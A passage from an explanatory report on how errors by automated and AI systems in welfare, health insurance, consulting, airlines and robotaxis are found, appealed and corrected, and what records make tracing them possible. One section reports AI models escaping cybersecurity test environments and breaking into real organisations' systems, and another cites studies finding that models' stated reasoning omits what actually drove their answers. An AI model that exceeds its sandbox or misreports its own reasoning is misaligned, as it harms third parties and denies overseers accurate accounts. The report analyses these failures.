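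The first Australian fault partly supports this argument, because DEWR stopped a whole category of cancellations with one decision and could name each person affected. But agencies have often found it harder than the argument implies to fix a fault and list the people it affected.

Software can be slow to change. In the VA case, similar errors were still occurring more than six months after the auditors' first briefing. In Australia, after the head of DEWR ordered the first pause, the system wrongly cancelled payments for another 45 people under a related rule. Carney also describes a British case involving Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The system handled the timing of wages in a way that made some people's benefits swing sharply from month to month. In response to adverse findings, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too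 much.

A search for wrong decisions works only if the records show which cases the fault affected. Nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases, so to count those that had reached a tribunal, staff later had to go through debt files by hand, looking for people who had supposedly earned the same amount every fortnight. There were many more internal reviews, too many to check by hand, so the number of people who challenged a debt through internal review is still unknown.

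Even a complete list of the people affected does not show what each person is owed. The VA could easily list every family whose claim mentioned hypertension, but it would need a medical opinion to tell whether a particular death was related to military service. DEWR had a list of 964 people and still had to review every case. Reopening decisions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as a widow who has come to rely on a benefit that the program should not have approved.

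Automation can make it easier to stop an error and find the people affected if the error comes from a clear rule and the agency kept good records. It helps much less with deciding what to pay them. The advantage will probably be smaller with newer AI. If a language model misreads some applicants' letters because of their wording, the database may have no field that separates those letters from the rest.

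### Making an agency reopen the other files

An agency that could find every case may still prefer not to, because repayment is expensive and automation is often meant to save money. Carney imagines a legal scheme that otherwise has the same features as Robodebt, to test whether Australia's reforms since then would overcome this reluctance. He asks whether people would know that a program had made the decision, whether they could get their own case reviewed, whether a successful review would lead to corrections for everyone else, and whether the government would act once the flaw became public.

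Carney is fairly positive about individual reviews but doubts that the other safeguards are strong enough. Departments still do not have to reveal how their programs work. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals can now report a wider problem to the department responsible, which has three months to say what it has done. But nothing guarantees that the department will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

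The first such referral concerned how officials had assigned people's earnings to particular fortnights. The tribunal identified the problem quickly and officials suspended debt recovery fairly promptly, but the advisory council that received the referral declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal never detected the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached outside review, so Carney argues that better reviews are necessary but far from sufficient. He suggests new regulators and oversight to find problems without waiting for a complaint.

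Gules-Guctas reaches a similar conclusion from the American cases, calling for coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixing problems afterwards. The Australian cancellations support both arguments, since the department learned of one fault from lawyers working on a different matter and came across the other while changing its software. Agencies would still have to reopen files, because better oversight would not prevent every fault, but they could find faults sooner and reopen a few months of decisions instead of several years.

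## Do appeals reveal wrong automated decisions?

An institution that does not inspect its own decisions learns about its errors mainly from people who appeal. Few people do, and they are not typical, so the results of appeals are easy to misread. Some of the best figures come from American health insurers, which make tens of millions of decisions a year and publish data on appeals.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

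The number of errors that appeals correct depends on three quantities:

errors reversed = wrong decisions × share of them appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments, and patients appeal 20% of those refusals and win 90% of the appeals, then appeals correct 180 errors and leave 820 in force. Working backwards from successful appeals to the number of wrong decisions is hard, because it requires the appeal and overturn rates for wrong decisions alone, and nobody has a list of those decisions. The rates that insurers publish cover right and wrong decisions together.

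People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, since they expect to win. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly denied patients appeal, but only 1% of the others do. The insurer receives 50 appeals against wrong denials and nine against correct ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it overturns 50 of the 59 denials, or 85%, even though only 10% of all its denials were wrong.

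### Medicare Advantage denials in 2024

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. More than half of its members get coverage through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all of these members need prior authorization for some services, which means the insurer has to approve the treatment before it will pay. The percentages below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The last two counts are calculated from these percentages.

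| Stage | Number in 2024 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | About 471,500 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,500 | 80.7% of appeals |

These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

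If insurers decided every appeal correctly, at least 9.3% of the denials were wrong, because insurers reversed that share of them. If all 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 98%. A more realistic upper limit comes from assuming that appealed denials were at least as likely to be wrong as unappealed ones. The error rate then can't be higher than the overturn rate of 81%, so it lies between 9% and 81%.

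| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials that were wrong | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,500 | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 743,000 | 18% | 51% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 45% | 21% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 81% | 11.5% |

Every row fits the published figures equally well. The true error rate could even exceed 81% if many patients with valid claims were too ill to appeal.

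For some insurers, appeals provide almost no information about how many denials were wrong. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of denials, and the insurer overturned 51% of the denials they appealed. Appeals therefore exposed errors in less than 1% of its denials and left more than 98% untested.

Checking a random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a small sample of Medicare Advantage insurers' prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, so appeals reversed about 6% of all denials. On these figures, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrong denials, and the error rate among all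 denials was far below the overturn rate among appealed ones. The sample is old, and insurers' use of algorithms has changed since.

### When a reversal is not an admission of error

Even the lower limit of 9.3% holds only if each reversal corrected a real mistake. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have decided reasonably based on the information it had.

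Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, a public quality score. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial rather than risk a lower rating.

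Insurers overturn a smaller share of appealed denials where no automatic outside review follows. In 2025, according to KFF, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has such a review, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. If so, two insurers with equally accurate initial decisions could have quite different overturn rates.

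The share of appealed Medicare Advantage denials that were overturned fell from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. This is not good evidence of improvement, because the 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and may include later stages of appeal. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from the 2025 data what share of all denials they reversed.

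#### Care after a hospital stay

The inspector general's 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay show that an overturn rate can be misleading on its own. KFF summarises the rates for three types of facility. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
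| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers reversed a similar share of denials for long-term care hospitals, rehabilitation and skilled nursing, although overturn rates on appeal make the skilled nursing denials look far worse than the others. For every 100 requests, insurers denied and later approved about eight for long-term care hospitals, seven for rehabilitation and two for skilled nursing.

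Even so, the 95% overturn rate suggests that something is going wrong in the initial reviews. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general's report on skilled nursing, concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. It covers requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators deal with any breakdowns in the initial reviews. The administrators did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendation.

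### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Half of those skilled nursing requests went through naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

NaviHealth also built nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over it in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that his family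 then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict, so its figures don't show how accurate the tool is. They also concern admission to a nursing facility, whereas Lokken's dispute was about when his coverage should end.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool nH Predict in place of doctors to decide what to cover, and required employees to follow it or risk losing their jobs. It also alleges that the company knew that the tool had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

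The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes an allegation that patients who appealed got more than 90% of claim denials reversed. This figure, which has spread widely on social media, is the overturn rate among appealed denials. Even if it is accurate, it does not mean that nine out of ten of the tool's estimates, or of all denials, were wrong.

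The second number, 0.2%, probably describes a different group of people. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the lawsuit, linked it to KFF research on denials in 2021. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* found an appeal rate just below 0.2%, but for people who bought insurance through HealthCare.gov. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024. Most denials still went unchallenged, but the appeal rate was more than 50 times the complaint's figure.

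#### What the court has decided

No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anyone care or that its estimates were inaccurate. UnitedHealth's health services business, Optum, says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need. A spokesperson told Becker's that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

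In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents say that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the case now depends on whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how often the tool was wrong.

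In March 2026 the same court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

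That increase is hard to attribute to the algorithm, because the contractor and the tool came into use at the same time. NaviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than those of insurers' own staff or other contractors, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, by Becker's. Evidence before the court indicates that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility, so something else must explain those denials.

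*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

#### Appeals that do not end the dispute

Patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before they can sue over a Medicare denial. None of the plaintiffs had done so, but they also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial as soon as a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the final stages, so nobody could complete the process and go to court. Judge Tunheim had to treat these allegations as true at that point in the case, and he let the plaintiffs proceed because of them.

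If the first allegation is true, some of the successful appeals in the statistics did little to help the patients. If the second is true, UnitedHealth could keep judges from reviewing a disputed practice by giving in to the most persistent patients.

### Why so few people appeal

Winning an appeal can take longer than a patient can wait. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital. After a denial, patients already in a nursing facility have to pay for further care themselves or leave. Some of them would win an appeal but can't afford to stay until it is decided.

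Deadlines can also be very short. Medicare's rules let a plan give as little as two days' notice that it will stop paying for a nursing facility. The patient, who may be recovering from a stroke or an operation, normally has to request a fast-track review by noon on the day before coverage ends.

Patients may also not know that software was involved. If they read that physicians make coverage decisions, they have reason to assume a doctor considered their case and to accept the answer. Even those who want to object may struggle with the paperwork. KFF found in earlier research that a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding specific terms their insurer used.

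Appeals are even rarer in marketplace insurance. Likelier's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, quoting KFF's analysis, reports fewer than 263,000 appeals for about 85 million denied claims. Insurers reversed 34% of the appealed denials, or roughly one in every 1,000 denials overall. These were denials of claims for payment rather than of requests for permission to treat. This may partly explain why appeals are rarer, since a doctor waiting to treat a patient has a stronger reason to help with an appeal.

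The European Union's Digital Services Act removes several of these obstacles for people whose posts or accounts an online platform restricts. Platforms must give reasons for the decision and disclose any use of automation in it. All but the smallest must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't decide them by software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

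The act also requires these platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Complaint figures alone would leave the same uncertainty as in health insurance, because someone whose post is removed may just write another instead of complaining.

### If AI makes appealing easier

Patients probably use chatbots to write appeals to insurers, since a chatbot can draft a letter in minutes and people without lawyers already use AI to write lawsuits. But in Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed barely changed, from 11.7% in 2023 to 11.5% in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Reviewers still had about a quarter more appeals to decide, roughly 470,000 instead of 370,000, because insurers denied more requests.

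Any later effect will be hard to see because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, and none of the required figures covers how patients prepared their appeals.

Suppose AI tools had raised the 2024 appeal rate from 11.5% to 50%, and 40% of the additional appeals had succeeded. Insurers would have reversed about a million denials instead of 380,500, while the overturn rate would have fallen from 81% to 49%. The original denials would have been the same, but someone who looked only at the overturn rate might conclude that insurers had become more accurate.

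Reviewers would have had more than four times as many appeals to decide. Without extra staff, they would have had less than a quarter of the time for each, and might have rejected sound appeals or approved weak ones to keep up. Patients would also have waited longer. Even so, if appeals of wrong denials had risen in the same proportion, reviewers would have corrected fewer errors only if the success rate of those appeals had dropped by more than three-quarters.

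## How do companies correct AI errors in products and paid work?

A Medicare patient whose insurer refuses treatment can appeal, but people harmed by other companies' AI errors often have no set procedure. They have to rely on a contract, a lawsuit, a regulator or the press, unless the company looks for its own mistakes.

### Why a company would admit an error

Admitting an error embarrasses a company and costs it money immediately, while hiding the error does neither unless someone finds out. Suppose admitting an error would cost $100,000 and getting caught hiding it would cost $500,000. A company that cares only about money will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

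Contracts and liability make errors more expensive, because clients can reclaim fees and customers can sue for their losses. Regulators can go further and order a company to stop. Bad press can drive customers away, but only if a customer or journalist can recognise the error.

A company can make these corrections only if it knows about the error. Searching for errors costs money, and a company that finds one may have to report it or pay for it, so it can have a financial reason not to look.

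### Deloitte's refund

Software used by DEWR, an Australian government department, unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. In December 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind those penalties worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Three days earlier, an employee of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had emailed Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the draft. The list, which the department later released in *Documents Released Under FOI*, included three footnotes with links to missing pages and several more with links broken by a stray space. The employee did not ask whether the cited works existed.

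Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, told reporters that one cited book had to be either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it, according to Newsday. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report, a journalist took an academic's list of errors to DEWR. The list included two nonexistent books, an article that nobody could find, and an article by the Robodebt scholar Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title and for a point it did not make. Five days later the journalist told DEWR about a fabricated court quotation. Deloitte had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of the 2019 order in *Amato*, the case that brought down Robodebt, but the order has no such paragraphs.

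Deloitte immediately apologised to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and blamed poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September it told the finance department that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors, because staff had used it to summarise a legal case and complete and format citations. DEWR had approved AI tools only for analysing computer code. In a letter of 8 September, published in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw objected that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. She demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because that payment was for a report of professional quality.

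Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, five weeks after the journalist's first inquiry. In October, DEWR confirmed the refund, which was about 22% of the contract's value. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted a full refund. The size of the refund depended on how the contract divided the payments, and nobody appears to have estimated the cost of the errors. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed its own review and oversight processes.

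#### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte said that the corrections did not change any finding or recommendation. It based this on a review that it called independent but that its own chief risk officer had directed. DEWR accepted that the substance of the report stood.

The claim is plausible for the technical findings, which drew on computer code, internal documents and interviews, but less convincing for the legal analysis. Rudge pointed out that the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, so misquoting a judge was a more serious error than inventing a book. If Deloitte could replace the false sources without changing any recommendations, the recommendations had probably never depended on them. Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy". A client paying for evidence-based advice also has reason to object if the cited sources played no part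 in the recommendations.

The correction was also incomplete. In its letter, Deloitte wrote that it had updated the report's methodology to record the approved use of AI on computer code, but it did not mention the other use of AI, which had probably caused the errors.

### Compensation from Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

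*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how the airline responded to its chatbot's error. Moffatt applied for a partial refund within a week and in February 2023 sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but would not refund the difference in fares.

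Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. In February 2024 he ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

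Air Canada admitted the error within days of seeing the proof, but Moffatt waited another year for an order to pay. Few people would spend that long pursuing a few hundred dollars, so the threat of such claims puts little pressure on a company whose errors are small and numerous. The tribunal had only Moffatt's claim to decide, so its ruling did not help any other customers who had received the same answer. Air Canada could have searched for them if it had kept records of the chats.

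The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case may not involve AI in the modern sense, since the airline did not explain how its chatbot worked and Moffatt used it about three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### Waymo's recalls

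Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, owns all its cars. When it recalls them for a software fault, it can send new software to the whole fleet without having to contact owners or wait for them to visit a garage.

In November 2025, Waymo corrected a software fault in its self-driving cars. A release two months earlier had made some cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in 12 days, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

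Waymo was confident enough in the fix to refuse a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining new school bus incidents that happened in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

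In a similar case, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated them all between 16 and 29 June (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

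On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had finished the update to fix the problem two weeks before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

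Both earlier updates reached every affected car in about two weeks, but the cars went on making what look like the same mistakes. The later incidents may have had different causes, and a larger fleet would have more incidents even if each car drove no worse. Still, it is hard to know in advance whether this kind of fix will work. A programmer can check a benefits rule against the law it is supposed to follow, but a car has to meet many closed lanes, under varied conditions, before anyone can tell how well it recognises them.

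Even without knowing how to fix its cars, Waymo could at least keep them off freeways. In May, it had also limited where its cars could drive when it recalled 3,791 of them for entering flooded roads. This kind of remedy works when a company can switch off the faulty function and keep the rest. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). California will keep its ban until the company shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

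Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show whether a particular fault has been fixed. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles, but many of those miles were driven with software versions no longer in use. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing.

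### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the second day Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April.

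Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began working with them to repair the effects. It published its account three days later, with no mention of compensation.

Anthropic's review missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the records, and that they had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. After that discovery, the company scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. By September Anthropic had notified everyone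 affected and agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

A smaller check would probably have found nothing. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A company that wants to find every rare and serious error has to check every run.

### Who paid for finding the errors

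| Company | Work done by outsiders | Work done by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | An academic and a journalist found false sources, and the client's staff checked the references | Reviewed the report after the complaint |
| Air Canada | A customer kept a screenshot and argued the case without a lawyer | Noted the error after the complaint |
| Waymo (school buses) | A school district documented 19 violations, and regulators investigated | Monitored its cars and traced the cause |
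| Anthropic | The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing | Searched its own test records |

Deloitte and Air Canada left most of the work of finding their errors to other people, who got little for it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to refund Moffatt's C$125 in fees, and Deloitte's refund went to DEWR, not to Rudge. Courts sometimes do more for people who find errors. For example, an Illinois law firm had to pay the opponents who exposed its fake citations. A client could write a similar term into a contract, requiring a supplier whose report contains false sources to pay for an outside check of the whole document.

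Waymo had its own monitoring, but the Austin school district did part of the work of finding errors by collecting evidence and sending it to the company, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025).

Anthropic paid for its own search, and hardly anyone else could have done it, because the company held the records and the victims did not know they had been attacked. It began looking only after a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also traces the review to that announcement. When one company admits an error, others can learn where to look. But the company that admits it faces the embarrassment while its competitors' customers share the benefit, so companies probably disclose less than would be good for everyone.

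### Errors that companies never disclose

Incident databases can include only AI errors that have been made public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of these databases. Its entry on the Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates from 1 September, a month after the company's announcement. The AI-generated summary lists three organisations and dates the incidents from April onwards. It leaves out the January incident, which Anthropic had found in August but not yet announced. The number of entries therefore depends on disclosure and press attention as well as on the number of errors, and a rise could mean that companies have become more honest.

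Private settlements also keep errors out of public view. If Air Canada had paid the C$650.88 when its employee admitted the mistake, there would have been no ruling. Deloitte marked its letter about the corrections confidential, but the letter became public because the client, a government department, had to answer a freedom of information request. A private client might have accepted the refund without disclosing the errors.

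Regulators can sometimes infer that there are errors they have not seen. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025 over a single incident, it judged that others were highly likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The 19 violations in the Austin school district suggest that NHTSA was right. To make the same kind of estimate for chatbots or consulting reports, an outsider would need to know how many answers or reports a company produces with AI and how often similar ones are wrong.

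An anonymous survey of employees could uncover some errors that companies know about and have kept quiet, but it would miss errors they haven't found. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff could honestly have said they knew of no real organisations that the company's models had broken into during these tests.

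## What records are needed to trace and reverse an error?

Jake Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. The screenshot could not show why the chatbot gave that answer or which other customers received it. Answering those questions requires an audit record, which an organisation has to create while the system is running because nobody can recover much of it later.

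### One refused benefit

Suppose Ana applies for an allowance for people whose disability will last at least another year. Her doctor writes that she "is not expected to recover within a year". The agency's AI system drops the "not" in its summary and recommends refusal. An official shortens the summary and signs the refusal. The city housing office, which gives a rent discount to anyone who receives the allowance, then ends Ana's discount.

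| What the record should contain | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input: the form and letter as the system received them | Did the model misread the letter, or did the scanner lose a word? |
| Model, version and settings | Who else's case went through the same system? |
| Instructions the agency gave the model | Did the agency describe the one-year rule correctly? |
| Output: the summary and recommendation | Did the AI make the mistake, or did the official? |
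| What the official opened and changed | Did anyone compare the summary with the letter? |
| Final decision, with its reasons, date and signatory | What exactly can Ana appeal, and by when? |
| Who received or relied on the decision | Who has to hear about the correction? |

Ana may not need all of these records to win her appeal. She can show the tribunal her doctor's letter, and the tribunal can decide that she qualifies without knowing how the mistake happened. The agency needs the other records to prevent further errors and find earlier ones. If it did not keep the AI's output, it cannot tell whether to retrain one official or recheck thousands of AI summaries.

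An agency that stored each letter with its AI summary could reread all the cases handled by the AI version that made the error. If it had stored only its decisions, it would have to ask everyone it had refused to resend their letters.

The record of what the official did also matters when an organisation says that people make its decisions, as UnitedHealth does in the nH Predict lawsuit. A signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because an official can sign a letter without opening it.

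No published study appears to have sampled AI systems in everyday use and tested whether outsiders could reconstruct decisions from their logs. The evidence from older rule-based systems is not encouraging, since the files on Robodebt and Australia's payment cancellations often contained too little information or were too poorly labelled for anyone to reconstruct decisions easily.

### Telling everyone who relied on the error

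If Ana wins her appeal, the agency can restore her allowance in a day, but her rent discount will come back only if the housing office learns of the correction. If the housing office looks up her current status each month, it will see the change. If it copied the refusal into its own files, the agency has to know about the copy and send the housing office the correction.

Published errors are harder to trace. Legal databases list later rulings that cite a decision, and scholarly indexes list later papers that cite a paper. A court or journal could use these lists to contact some of the people affected, but they don't show who acted on the text without citing it. A retraction notice reaches only readers who return to the publication. Deleting the faulty version makes tracing even harder, as the appeals judges found when a Mississippi court removed its order from the public docket.

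European data-protection law partly helps people like Ana. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that corrects someone's personal data must tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the names of the actual recipients, not just a description such as "business partners". These rights cover only personal data, so they would not help a scientist who relied on a paper with invented references.

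### Why the agency can't just run the model again

An agency that didn't store the model's output might give Ana's letter to the model again. A correct new summary wouldn't show that the official made the mistake, though the agency may conclude that it does.

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and most systems then choose partly at random. An operator can turn the randomness off, so the model always picks the most probable piece, but the output may still vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing. When two pieces are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore all the text that follows.

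An AI model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (short pieces of text). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers also rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched, but this made the model slower. An agency could therefore ask its supplier for repeatable output, though it would still need the exact model, settings, instructions and input to reproduce an answer.

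Suppliers update AI models and withdraw old ones, sometimes within a year or two. A system that searches the web or a case database may find different documents the second time it runs.

Rerunning the model can still help estimate how common a fault is. If the model drops the "not" in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the agency has good reason to check other letters with similar wording. But even 1,000 correct summaries would not prove that the original summary was correct.

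### Why the model's explanation is not enough

The agency could also ask the model why it recommended refusal. The model would produce a fluent answer, but it would generate that answer afresh from the file and the question. The answer may give a reason that would justify the refusal but played no part in the recommendation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The models' step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

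Models that reason at length before answering have a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which hints were added to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose hints more often, but an agency still couldn't tell from an explanation alone whether it was accurate.

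It makes sense to store any reasons the model gave at the time, because the official may have relied on them. They are evidence of what the official read but only a clue to what caused the recommendation. To test a suspected cause, investigators can change one thing in the input, such as the wording of the doctor's letter, and compare the results over many runs.

### What EU law requires

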